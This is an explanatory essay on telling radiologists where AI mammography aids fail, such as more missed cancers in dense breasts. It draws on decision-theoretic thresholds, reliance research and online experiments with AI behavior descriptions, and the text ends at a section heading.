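# Telling people where an AI aid fails when errors are costly: reliance and caution in radiology and other high-stakes classification

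## Behavior descriptions, costly errors and the question left open

Some radiologists read screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms) with an AI aid, software that marks suspicious areas and scores each examination for cancer risk. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint distortion in dense breast tissue on an examination the aid has cleared, and she learned in training that the aid misses more cancers in dense breasts than in others. She can recall the woman (call her back for further examination), clear her, or ask a colleague for a second look. The warning is relevant to that choice but doesn't settle it. Researchers in human-computer interaction have tested such warnings in online tasks where a mistake has almost no consequences for the participant. It is much less clear how people use them when a mistake can delay a cancer diagnosis.

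The radiologist is hypothetical, but her warning has a basis in research. Sung Eun Song, a radiologist at Korea University Anam Hospital in Seoul, and her colleagues ran commercial AI software on the mammograms of 1,082 women with invasive breast cancer. Hall's *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* reports that the software missed 154 of 1,097 cancers (14%). It was more likely to miss cancers that were small, low-grade, in dense tissue or outside the usual mammary zones, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Lisa Mullen of Johns Hopkins University used this finding to advise radiologists who use AI to look closely at dense breasts and search carefully for small lesions.

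### Statements about a kind of case

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) introduced the term "behavior description" for a statement that tells users how an AI performs on a subgroup, a set of cases that share a feature the user can recognize. The description may give an accuracy or a typical error. The paper's examples include a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time and a captioning system that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. In the paper's experiments, participants read that the AI confused Cactus Wrens with House Wrens 60% of the time. The researchers advise developers to keep descriptions short and actionable, and to reserve them for failures that are common or have serious consequences.

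According to Cabrera and colleagues, the reason to describe a fault instead of repairing it is that developers often can't repair it, since fixing one fault in a neural network can create others and the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find. Describing a fault also takes data. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google team that built an aid for grading prostate cancer. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, wanted to know how the aid performed on the subtypes they found hard, but at first the team couldn't tell them because nobody had labelled the subtypes. Medical reporting guidelines call for performance in key subgroups, as *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) notes, so the data needed to describe faults exist for at least some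 products.

Unlike a behavior description, an explanation of a single output concerns why the AI produced that result, for instance through a heat map over the part of the image that weighed most. Explanations can be unfaithful to the model behind them, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that a convincing one can lead a doctor to follow flawed advice. A behavior description can also be wrong, but anyone with enough cases of known outcome can check it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), from five radiology societies, makes a similar distinction between transparency about a system's capabilities, limits and expected accuracy, and explainability, which concerns how it reaches a decision. Clinicians seem to want transparency at least as much as explainability. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues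 (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists, who asked for far more than the reasoning behind particular outputs. They wanted to know the aid's strengths and limitations in advance, much as they know the habits of a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

A confidence score, like an explanation, belongs to one case. Transpara, a commercial aid for mammography, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In August 2026 Marthe Larsen of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health and her colleagues published an analysis of its scores on 200,000 examinations, sorted by breast density. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random examination with cancer scores higher than a random one without, fell from 0.955 in the least dense breasts to 0.857 in the densest, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture*. That fall is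 the stuff of a behavior description. It gives a radiologist a reason to be warier of a low score on a dense breast than of the same score on a fatty one. (If developers had calibrated the score within every density group, so that each score matched the actual frequency of cancer there, the description would add little.)

Even this large fall in performance depends on which cancers the researchers count. It appears when they include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening examination and before the next round. Among cancers that screening found, performance did not differ significantly between density groups. DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* reports that the aid gave its top score to 93.3% of those cancers in the densest breasts and 86.7% in the least dense. A vendor could therefore truthfully tell radiologists either that performance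 falls in dense breasts or that it does not differ significantly by density. Small local tests won't settle whether an aid does worse in dense breasts. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* found no drop for another algorithm, but with 15 malignancies in 156 breasts, it could easily have missed a drop.

### Two kinds of error among 1,000 women

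A false negative is a condition that is present but missed, and a false positive is a condition that is reported but absent. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader or the aid flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader or the aid clears. Prevalence is the share of cases in which the condition is present. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 117,709 screening examinations included 937 cancers, a prevalence of about 8 per 1,000. The table uses that prevalence and an imaginary aid with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%.

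| 1,000 screened women | Cancer present | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid flags the examination | 6 | 99 (false positives) | 105 |
| Aid clears the examination | 2 (false negatives) | 893 | 895 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Only 6 of the 105 flags are right, although the aid is right about 899 women overall. Software that cleared everyone would be right about 992 and find no cancers. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor behavior description when disease is rare and one kind of error does more harm than the other. Cabrera and colleagues used such a description in one task, telling participants that the AI was only 40% accurate on short reviews. A radiologist told that an aid is 40% accurate in dense breasts still doesn't know whether to expect missed cancers or false alarms. The pathologists Cai and colleagues consulted wanted to know which way the aid tends to err, grading cancers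 too high or too low.

Now suppose that the aid's sensitivity is 50% in dense breasts, with everything else unchanged. The roughly 900 women it clears now include four with cancer instead of two. A radiologist warned of this would double her estimate of the risk in a woman the aid has cleared, from about 2 per 1,000 to a little over 4. The relative change is large but the absolute change is small, and whether it should alter her decision depends on what she sees in the image and how serious each error would be.

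A radiologist rarely finds out soon whether she was right. Follow-up tests after a recall reveal a false positive within the screening program, but a false negative may become known only when the cancer is found later. *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance*, an analysis of a program in New South Wales, therefore counted cancers diagnosed outside the program up to 24 months after screening.

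### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Brady and colleagues use the older term automation bias for the tendency to favor a system's decisions over human ones, and expect it to be worse when a radiologist is tired or has too few colleagues. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two candidate answers followed its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

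The percentage of correct advice people follow and the percentage of wrong advice they override should be reported separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer AI advice raised appropriate reliance, which combines the two, from 61.8% to 66.9% of trials. Participants followed the AI more often, and that alone raised the total because the AI was right in 75% of trials. They did not get better at telling good advice from bad. In a task where the AI's errors are rare but serious, the same change could do more harm than good. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using one score for accepting correct advice and another for keeping a correct judgment when the advice is wrong.

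A radiologist who learns that the aid is weak on dense images has reason to trust herself instead only if she is better at reading them, and she may not be. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes an analysis of 38 million mammography examinations in which false-negative readings were 46% more likely for women with heterogeneously dense breasts and 86% more likely for those with extremely dense breasts. *Mammography Study Reveals Limitations with DBT in Women with Extremely Dense Breasts* (Hall, 2026) covers a study in which tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography, had a sensitivity of only 61.8% in extremely dense breasts. In Song's study, radiologists also missed about a third of the cancers that the software missed.

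Cai and colleagues also faced this comparison when they wrote the training materials for the prostate aid. Pathologists could do little with the aid's performance figures because they did not know their own, so the team wrote a description based on the pathologist's own opinion. It advised pathologists who were hesitating between grade group 1 and grade group 2 to consider the aid's suggestion carefully if it called grade group 1, to avoid overcalling. In a study with 20 pathologists, 17 gave feedback afterwards, and nine of them mentioned this advice. With the aid, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the two groups hardly differed. The team compared the groups after the fact, and attentive pathologists may both remember instructions and use software well. The result still offers a rare look at practising specialists using a behavior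 description, though no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

### The question as its authors left it

Cabrera and colleagues found that behavior descriptions raised accuracy above that of unaided participants in two of three tasks, but their participants were online workers with little expertise in what they were classifying. The researchers wrote that effects might vary in settings with consequential outcomes, "such as a radiologist classifying tumors". When errors have much more serious consequences, people who see a description "may update their mental models differently or act more conservatively". A mental model is a person's working picture of how the AI behaves.

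The sentence contains two conjectures, one about what radiologists believe and one about how they act. A radiologist who fears missing a cancer might read "misses more cancers in dense breasts" and conclude that the aid is unreliable everywhere. Or she might take the description to mean only what it says, but still decide differently from an online worker because the consequences are more serious. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities if they record only final decisions. Comparing radiologists with online workers wouldn't be enough either, because Cabrera and colleagues also suspected that professionals' expertise might lead them to notice AI failures more often or be less influenced by descriptions.

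"More conservatively" is even harder to define, because it has at least three meanings. It can mean acting on weaker suspicion, so that the radiologist recalls women she would otherwise have cleared. It can mean keeping one's own judgment when the AI disagrees. Or it can mean declining to decide, or asking for a second look, instead of classifying the case.

In the opening example, the radiologist sees something and the aid does not, so acting on weak suspicion and relying on her own judgment both lead to recall. The two lead to different decisions when the aid flags an examination in which she sees nothing. A reader who acts on weak suspicion recalls the woman, while a self-reliant reader clears her. A radiologist who recalls every patient the aid flags is very cautious about missing cancer but not at all self-reliant. A study built only from cases that the AI misses therefore cannot show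 which of the two kinds of caution its participants have.

Withholding is already routine in some screening programs. In Norway, two radiologists independently read every examination, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Development of AI algorithms in BreastScreen Norway*. The German program in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* holds consensus conferences where readers discuss cases together. A second look can help. Gu and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three pathologists, each working with an AI, increased acceptance of correct advice by about 9% and resistance to wrong advice by about 31%, compared with a single pathologist working with the AI. But a second look takes specialists' time, and someone must still make the decision.

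Usage in the literature does not help much. In the small mammography study with 15 malignancies, a "more conservative" decision rule is one that requires a higher risk of cancer before further work-up, the opposite of acting on weaker suspicion. This kind of caution is meant to avoid needless procedures.

The right kind of caution depends on whether the stakes or the cost ratio has risen. Higher stakes make all errors more harmful, so a missed cancer and a needless biopsy might both become twice as harmful. A higher cost ratio makes a false negative more harmful relative to a false positive. Only a higher cost ratio lowers the action threshold, which is the probability of disease above which it is better to act than to clear the case.

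The pathologists in the Google project considered false negatives worse than false positives and reacted far more strongly to them. They expected to catch a false alarm on review, but nothing would draw their eye to a tumor the aid had missed. Yet some found it particularly alarming when the aid overcalled the most severe cancer pattern, so the more feared error can change from case to case even within one disease.

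No published experiment appears to vary both the behavior description and the cost of error with practising clinicians. The available evidence includes the theory of decisions under unequal costs, online experiments that vary descriptions or the cost of error, and reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of past cases whose true state is known. Experiments on blame and legal liability examine the consequences of error for the radiologist. Records from routine radiology, and from child welfare, courts and nursing, where officials and nurses use risk scores, show how people behave when the consequences are real, but they seldom include a controlled change in what people knew about the AI's failures.

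## What decision theory says a reader should do

A radiologist who sees a faint distortion on an examination the aid has cleared risks either recalling a healthy woman or clearing a woman with cancer. In decision theory, her choice should depend on only two quantities, the probability that the woman has cancer and the cost ratio, which is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. A behavior description changes the probability but, at least in the simplest version of the theory, does not affect the cost ratio.

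### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of cancer, and let FP and FN stand for the costs of a false positive and a false negative. If the radiologist recalls the woman, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × FP. If she clears her, the expected loss is p × FN. Recall is the better choice when

p × FN > (1 − p) × FP,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p) × FN gives

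p / (1 − p) > FP / FN.

The left side is the odds of cancer, the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. With a cost ratio of 100, the radiologist should recall a woman whenever the odds exceed 1 to 100. This is a probability of just under 1%, the action threshold. If she thinks a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall, it is sensible for her to recall a woman she considers 98% likely to be healthy.

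The cost of an error here is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been with the correct decision. A woman whose cancer is found still has cancer and still faces unpleasant, risky treatment. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives illustrative costs of 95 for undetected disease, 15 for disease that doctors detect and treat, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for correctly leaving a healthy person alone. Missing the disease is therefore 80 worse than finding it, so the cost ratio is 80/5, or 16, and the action threshold is 1/17, about 6%. If finding the disease made no difference to the patient, a false negative would have no cost and there would be no reason to act at any probability.

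The harm from a false positive also goes beyond the time spent at the clinic. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* lists anxiety, higher healthcare costs and the possibility that a woman who has had a false alarm skips later screening.

### How much a "clear" should reassure

When the aid clears an examination, cancer becomes less likely, but how much less depends on how often the aid clears women who have it. Among women with cancer, it clears a share equal to 1 − sensitivity. Among healthy women, it clears a share equal to its specificity. By Bayes' rule, the odds change as follows:

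odds after a "clear" = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Statisticians call the fraction the negative likelihood ratio. Fan, Thompson and colleagues used it in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) to assess software that removes mammograms from the radiologist's queue. The ratio works just as well for software that leaves the decision to the radiologist.

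In an invented case, a radiologist would put the chance of cancer at 4% from the image alone, which is odds of 1 to 24. The aid then clears the examination. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, this result multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, lowering them to 1 to 216. But if she has read that the aid's sensitivity is only 60% in dense breasts like this patient's, with the same specificity, the result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9, lowering them only to 1 to 54.

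Counting women gives the same result. Of 2,500 women with images like this one, 100 have cancer and 2,400 do not. The aid clears 2,160 of the healthy women whether its sensitivity is 90% or 60%. It also clears 10 of the women with cancer at 90% sensitivity, and 40 at 60%.

The description should lead the radiologist to judge cancer four times as likely as she otherwise would. This changes what she should do only if her cost ratio is between 54 and 216.

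| Cost ratio | Recall if the odds exceed | Without the description (odds 1 to 216) | With the description (odds 1 to 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 to 30 | Clear | Clear |
| 100 | 1 to 100 | Clear | Recall |
| 300 | 1 to 300 | Recall | Recall |

This has some consequences for what a description ought to contain. "Misses more cancers in dense breasts" gives the direction of the change without its size, and the size matters. At a cost ratio of 100, the radiologist in the example should override the aid only if its sensitivity in dense breasts is below about 78%. A fall from 90% to 80% would be real, and worth a developer's attention, and it still shouldn't change her decision about this woman. (The figure doesn't have to be precise, though. If she thinks the sensitivity is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, she should act exactly as if it were 60%, because the chance that the aid clears a cancer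 is the average of the two possibilities.)

At the same cost ratio, the description also changes the right decision only for women whose chance of cancer the radiologist would put between about 2% and 8% before seeing the aid's output. Below that range, the radiologist should accept the "clear" even in a dense breast, and above it, she should recall the woman anyway. Most screened women are far below 2%. A perfectly rational radiologist would therefore change few of her decisions after reading the description, and an experiment that averaged over all her cases could find almost no effect even if she used the description correctly.

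A description of a weakness can also be a reason to trust the aid more on other cases. Suppose the aid's average sensitivity is 90% over all cancers, and a fifth of cancers are in dense breasts, where its sensitivity is 60%. Its sensitivity for the rest must then be 97.5%. For a woman with fatty breasts and the same 4% suspicion, a "clear" should lower the odds of cancer to 1 to 864. A radiologist who responds to the description by trusting the aid less on every case has therefore adjusted in the wrong direction for most of her patients.

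The radiologist should still give weight to the aid's flags after reading this description. A flag multiplies the odds of cancer by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 for the average case and 6 in dense breasts. Suppose the radiologist sees almost nothing in the image of a woman with dense breasts and puts the odds at 1 to 500. A flag raises them to about 1 to 83. At a cost ratio of 100, the radiologist should recall this woman because of the flag. The radiologist should also recall the woman with the faint distortion, even though the aid cleared her.

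That complicates the measurement of reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. In the two cases just described, the radiologist follows the aid once and overrides it once, so her reliance is 50%. At a cost ratio of 50 she should clear both women, again following the aid once and overriding it once. Both decisions have reversed, but her reliance is still 50%. Anyone who wants to detect caution about missed cancers has to count overridden flags and overridden "clears" separately.

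### Why accuracy is too little to go on

Accuracy can mislead even where disease is common. In a subgroup where half the cases are diseased, aid A could find 60% of the diseased cases and never raise a false alarm, while aid B could find every diseased case but clear only 60% of the healthy ones. Both would be right 80% of the time.

Out of 100 such cases, A clears 50 healthy people and 20 with the disease, so the odds that a person it clears has the disease are 2 to 5. B clears 30 people, all healthy. If a false negative is more than two and a half times as bad as a false positive, the reader should follow up every case that A clears and none that B clears. Both aids are 80% accurate, so the reader can't choose the right policy from accuracy alone.

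If false negatives and false positives are equally costly, accuracy is enough for deciding whether to follow an aid in every case, because either aid makes 20 errors per 100 cases. That is probably why accuracy was an adequate description in online tasks such as judging reviews. But if a false negative is ten times as costly as a false positive, always following A loses 200 units per 100 cases, while always following B loses 20. Treating all 100 people as diseased, without an aid, would lose 50. A reader who always follows an 80% accurate aid can therefore lose four times as much as a reader with no aid.

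### Estimates of the cost ratio in mammography

Radiologists aren't given a cost ratio, and few could state their own. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, inferred one from what radiologists do. As a reader becomes more willing to recall women, she finds more cancers but also recalls more healthy women, and each additional cancer adds more false alarms than the last. If she balances the two errors perfectly, she stops when finding one more cancer is worth exactly the false alarms it adds. The number of false alarms she accepts for that last cancer is her cost ratio.

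The researchers applied this reasoning to data from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trials. Their estimates ranged from 66 to 227, depending on choices such as the rating scale, the statistical model, and how long they waited to verify that a woman was healthy. They argued for 162, give or take 14%, which they described as broadly consistent with values other researchers had reached earlier by other methods.

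A cost ratio of 162 puts the action threshold at about 0.6%, which was roughly the prevalence of cancer among the women in the trial. Recalling every woman whose risk is above average means recalling only a minority, because an unremarkable mammogram leaves most women well below the average. In the worked example, 162 lies between 54 and 216, so the radiologist should recall the woman if given the description and clear her otherwise. The same is true at the lowest estimate of the ratio, 66. At the highest, 227, the radiologist should recall her either way.

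The method's weak point is its assumption that radiologists already strike the best balance. If they recall too many women because they fear lawsuits, or too few because their clinic is short of appointments, the method treats this as how they value a missed cancer. The estimate is therefore useful for judging whether a new device fits current practice, but not whether that practice is right. Since the ratio of 162 is derived from what radiologists already do, telling them to apply it would amount to telling them to change nothing.

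Fan and colleagues used it for the first purpose, on a US study that simulated using software to remove 19.3% of mammograms from the queue. Sensitivity would have fallen from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity would have risen from 93.5% to 94.2%, so neither workflow was better on both measures. At the study's prevalence of 0.7%, the rounded figures imply about 3.5 more missed cancers and 695 fewer false alarms per 100,000 women, or roughly 199 false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed. The change is slightly beneficial at a cost ratio of 162 and slightly harmful at 227. Given the statistical uncertainty, they could not conclude that the software would have improved screening.

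Ratios from the United States may not apply elsewhere. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* notes that the number of false alarms people consider acceptable for one additional cancer varies, and that recall rates have traditionally been very low in the Netherlands. Fan and colleagues declined to use 162 for Europe, where radiologists train differently and two of them usually read each examination. They did analyze a Norwegian simulation on 122,969 mammograms, in which radiologists recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.61%. If software had cleared the 70% of examinations it scored lowest, the recall rate would have fallen to 1.2% and the detection rate to 0.53%. Per 10,000 examinations, that is 8 cancers missed and 192 needless recalls avoided, or 24 recalls avoided for each cancer missed. On those grounds alone, a screening program would accept the trade only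 if it considered a missed cancer less harmful than 24 needless recalls, although the calculation leaves out the time radiologists would save.

### When a second look is worth its cost

So far the radiologist has had two options, to recall the patient or to clear them. Multiplying the costs of a false positive and a false negative by ten doesn't change which option is better, because the action threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an experiment gives participants only two options and raises the cost of every error by the same factor, the theory predicts that their choices will stay the same.

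Decision theory does predict a change if the reader has a third option, such as asking for a second look. If a false positive carries a loss of 1 and a false negative a loss of 100, clearing the woman with odds of 1 to 54 has an expected loss of 100/55, or 1.82. Recalling her has an expected loss of 54/55, or 0.98, so recall is the better immediate choice. A second look that settled the matter for certain would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.98, so the radiologist shouldn't ask for one if it carries a loss of 3.

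At ten times the stakes, a needless recall carries a loss of 10 and a missed cancer a loss of 1,000. Immediate recall now has an expected loss of 9.8, so a second look that adds a loss of 3 is well worth taking, and it need not be conclusive. Consulting a colleague with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, whose errors are independent of those already made, would cut the expected loss from 9.8 to 2.8, or to 5.8 once the 3 for the second look is included. This assumes that the second look still adds only 3 when errors are ten times as harmful, which is plausible for ten minutes of a colleague's time but less so for a check that delays the diagnosis.

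*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives the general rule for a doctor who can treat, withhold treatment or test first. She should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat if it is above an upper threshold, and test if it is in between. If treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 10, leaving a sick patient untreated a loss of 1,000, and a conclusive test a loss of 3, the thresholds are 0.3% and 70%. If the first two losses are 1 and 100 instead, testing is never worthwhile.

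Without the description, the radiologist would put the odds at 1 to 216, prefer to clear the woman, and expect to lose 0.46 at the original stakes. She should start asking for second looks when the stakes reach about six and a half times their original level, or about three times if she has read the description. Between those levels, only the radiologist who has read the description should ask.

Cabrera and colleagues conjecture that people may "act more conservatively" when errors are serious, and decision theory helps specify what that could mean. Higher stakes at an unchanged cost ratio justify more checking but not more recalls. Neither higher stakes nor a higher ratio is in itself a reason for the radiologist to trust her own judgment over the aid's, because how much she should trust each depends on how often it is right.

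### People move their thresholds too little

Psychologists have compared this kind of prescription with behavior since the early days of signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is noisy. Each case leaves an impression of a certain strength, and the person answers "present" when the impression passes a cutoff, or criterion. The best cutoff is the action threshold expressed in units of perceived evidence. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives its position as ln(β)/d′, where β is the odds of the two possibilities multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake in each, and d′ measures how well the person can tell them apart.

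People shift their cutoffs in the right direction but usually not far enough. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people online two squares of dots for 300 milliseconds and asked them to pick the fuller one. One square had 100 dots and the other 85. On some trials, a correct "left" earned three points and a correct "right" one point, or the reverse. When participants saw the points before the dots, the median cutoffs for the two directions were 0.19 and −0.23, while the optimal values were 0.69 and −0.67. When they saw the points afterwards, the medians were 0.30 and −0.23, while the optimal values were 0.73 and −0.74. The medians had moved between a quarter and two fifths of the way to the optimum, roughly as if the larger reward had been worth one and a half points instead of three.

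The same participants adjusted better to probabilities than to rewards. When a cue announced that one side was three times as likely to be right, which calls for the same shift as a threefold reward, they made 70% to 80% of that shift. The researchers think people care about being correct and are reluctant to give up accuracy for points.

A behavior description gives information about probabilities, while the harm done by a missed cancer is part of the payoffs. If radiologists resemble these participants, they will give more weight to being told that the aid is weak in dense breasts than to how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. They may well not resemble them, since the task involved dots and points and nobody came to harm. If radiologists do give payoffs too little weight, the ratio of 162 that Abbey and colleagues inferred from radiologists' recall decisions would understate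 how bad radiologists think it is to miss a cancer.

People seem to adjust their answers too little even when the consequences of an error are made more vivid. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, had students memorize images of "suspicious" people and then pick them out on a simulated security patrol. The figures looked so alike that participants could barely distinguish old from new. In some blocks, the instructions stressed that they must not let a dangerous person go. In others, the instructions said that anyone they named would face "aggressive pursuit, probable injury, and capture", so they must not accuse the innocent. The sure way to avoid the forbidden error was to give the same answer every time. Yet the 55 students who received no feedback let 31% of the suspicious people go when told to miss nobody,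 and accused 39% of the innocent when told not to accuse the innocent.

Financial incentives made little difference in a second experiment, with 234 students. A correct answer earned 10 cents, the critical error cost 20 cents and the other error cost nothing. Either error also meant missing out on the 10 cents, so the critical error was three times as costly as the other. Participants' memories were so poor that the best policy was still to give the same answer throughout. They made the critical error about 30% of the time without feedback, and about 20% when the computer told them after each trial whether they had been right.

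Kantner and colleagues believe that participants kept relying on their own impressions even when those were almost worthless. A third experiment supports this: each participant did two patrols, one of them without having seen the suspicious people at all, and made only modestly fewer critical errors on that patrol. A radiologist's impression of a mammogram is far more informative than a student's memory of a computer-generated figure, so she has less need for an extreme cutoff. But in a subgroup where she herself reads poorly, the same habit would lead her to rely too much on her own impression.

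A reader who has an aid still has to choose her own cutoff. The signal-detection model in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the person and the software as two detectors, and the software's cutoff is preset. If the vendor chose that cutoff for a different cost ratio, the reader has to make the whole correction herself. She should apply a lenient cutoff to examinations that the aid flags and a strict one to those it clears, and the gap between the two should widen as the aid gets better. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes an early study in which participants listened for a sound while a light indicated when it was likely. They used different cutoffs with and without the light, but the gap was clearly smaller than it should have been.

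### What the model leaves out

The model includes only outcomes, not how they came about. A radiologist may feel worse about missing a cancer after dismissing the aid's flag than about missing one that the aid also missed, although the patient is no better off in the second case. Adding this regret to the cost of an error makes the cost ratio depend on the aid's output, and possibly also on what the radiologist has read about where the aid fails. She has a weaker excuse, to herself or to a court, for missing a cancer in a dense breast if she had read that the aid misses cancers in dense breasts.

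Blame and damage to reputation similarly affect the decision, though they harm the reader and not the patient. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who should adopt the AI's recommendation whenever her confidence in her own answer is below some level. If an evaluator can see how often she relies on the AI and marks her down for it, that level drops. If it drops from 80% to 70%, for example, a worker who is 75% confident will keep her own answer, even though following the AI would make her more accurate. To an observer this looks like distrust of the AI, but no description of the AI's behavior would change her choice.

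Following the calculation above also takes effort. It requires at least four cutoffs, one each for flagged and cleared examinations in dense and in fatty breasts. Kantner and colleagues review several explanations for why people shift their cutoffs too little, including that maintaining and moving a cutoff takes work. A reader with a long list of examinations may reasonably settle for one rule that is roughly right, but an analyst who ignores the reader's effort will count this as an error.

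The most serious omission in the arithmetic is that the radiologist and the aid may make the same mistakes. Multiplying the radiologist's odds by the aid's overall likelihood ratio is correct only if the aid is as likely to miss cancers that look faint to her as ones that look obvious, and if its specificity does not depend on what she sees in healthy women. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, makes a comparable assumption when it multiplies human accuracy by AI accuracy to get the chance that both are right. Song's study of missed cancers gives reason to doubt that the errors are independent. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the software missed, whereas they missed about 9% of all cancers in the US data that Fan and colleagues used. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but small, faint tumors are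 presumably hard for both radiologists and software to detect.

Suppose the aid finds 90% of all cancers but only 70% of those that look as faint as the one in the example. With specificity still at 90%, a "clear" divides the odds of cancer, initially 1 to 24, by 3 instead of 9, leaving them at 1 to 72. At a cost ratio of 100, the radiologist should then recall the woman even if her breasts are not dense and no description applies to her. If the aid cleared every examination that looked this faint, whether or not there was a cancer, its "clear" would carry no information and the odds would stay at 1 to 24. The radiologist therefore needs to know how often the aid finds cancers that look to her like this one, which she can learn only in part from its sensitivity for dense breasts.

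## Online experiments that show people where an AI fails

A radiologist who knew the aid's sensitivity in dense breasts could in principle decide how much to rely on it there. Most of the evidence on whether people use such information well comes from online workers sorting hotel reviews and bird photographs. Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker judged 30 cases in one of three tasks: deciding whether a hotel review was truthful or written by someone who had never stayed there, classifying a satellite image as one of ten kinds of scene, or identifying a bird as one of ten species.

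### A mock AI with two weak spots

In each task, 25 workers had no AI, 25 saw an AI's answer to every case, and 25 saw the AI's answers together with behavior descriptions. The researchers scripted the answers, so they knew how often the AI would be wrong. Of each worker's 30 cases, 20 came from the whole dataset, and the AI was right on 19 of these. The other ten came from two subgroups where it did badly.

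| Task | Group 1 (AI right on 2 of 5) | Group 2 (AI right on 1 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus Wrens and House Wrens | Red-bellied and Red-headed Woodpeckers |

Workers who got descriptions saw one beside each of these ten cases. For reviews, the description gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review. For satellite images and birds, it listed two classes and how often the AI confused them.

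Before starting, everyone with the AI read that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases (73%). The researchers accepted this gap because a realistic mix of cases would have made the task too long. An AI that is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 30% of weak ones is 90% accurate overall only if weak cases make up about 8% of the total, and here they made up a third. Someone using a real 90% accurate product would therefore see descriptions much less often than these workers did, and most cases would have none.

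Workers earned a flat $2 for about 15 minutes, with no bonus for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones. The researchers considered a bonus but decided that workers cared enough about having their work approved. Unaided workers classified 56% of the reviews correctly, compared with 51% in an earlier study that paid a bonus, so they seem to have tried. The experiment did not test how workers would use the descriptions if wrong answers were penalized.

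### Where the descriptions helped

The researchers excluded 16 workers, 13 for failing an attention check and three for scoring below 10%. The table lists the statistically significant differences among the remaining workers.

| Task | All 30 cases | 20 ordinary cases | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | AI with descriptions better than no AI | AI better than no AI, with or without descriptions | None | None |
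| Satellite images | None | AI better than no AI, with or without descriptions | None | None |
| Birds | AI with descriptions better than no AI | AI better than no AI, with or without descriptions | None | AI alone worse than no AI and worse than AI with descriptions |

Both overall gains are relative to having no AI. Workers who had the AI with descriptions did not do significantly better overall in any task than workers who had the same AI without them. That comparison matters to a hospital that already has an aid and is deciding whether to tell its radiologists where it fails. The experiments don't establish an overall benefit from adding descriptions, though with only about 25 workers in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

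The descriptions had their clearest direct benefit on the woodpeckers. Unaided workers could tell the two species apart fairly well. Workers who saw only the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes and did significantly worse than unaided workers, while those who also saw the descriptions did not. The descriptions therefore protected an ability people already had. This protection would be useful in radiology too, but it depends on radiologists being able to read the difficult cases without help.

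On the satellite images, the descriptions had few errors left to prevent, because unaided workers were right about 90% of the time and workers with the AI alone corrected its mistakes on clouds and golf courses without being prompted. The bird task was the only one in which workers with the AI and descriptions did better than both the AI alone and unaided workers.

Workers who saw the descriptions and workers who did not showed no measurable difference in their ratings of how helpful the AI was, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it again.

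### What workers could have done with the hotel reviews

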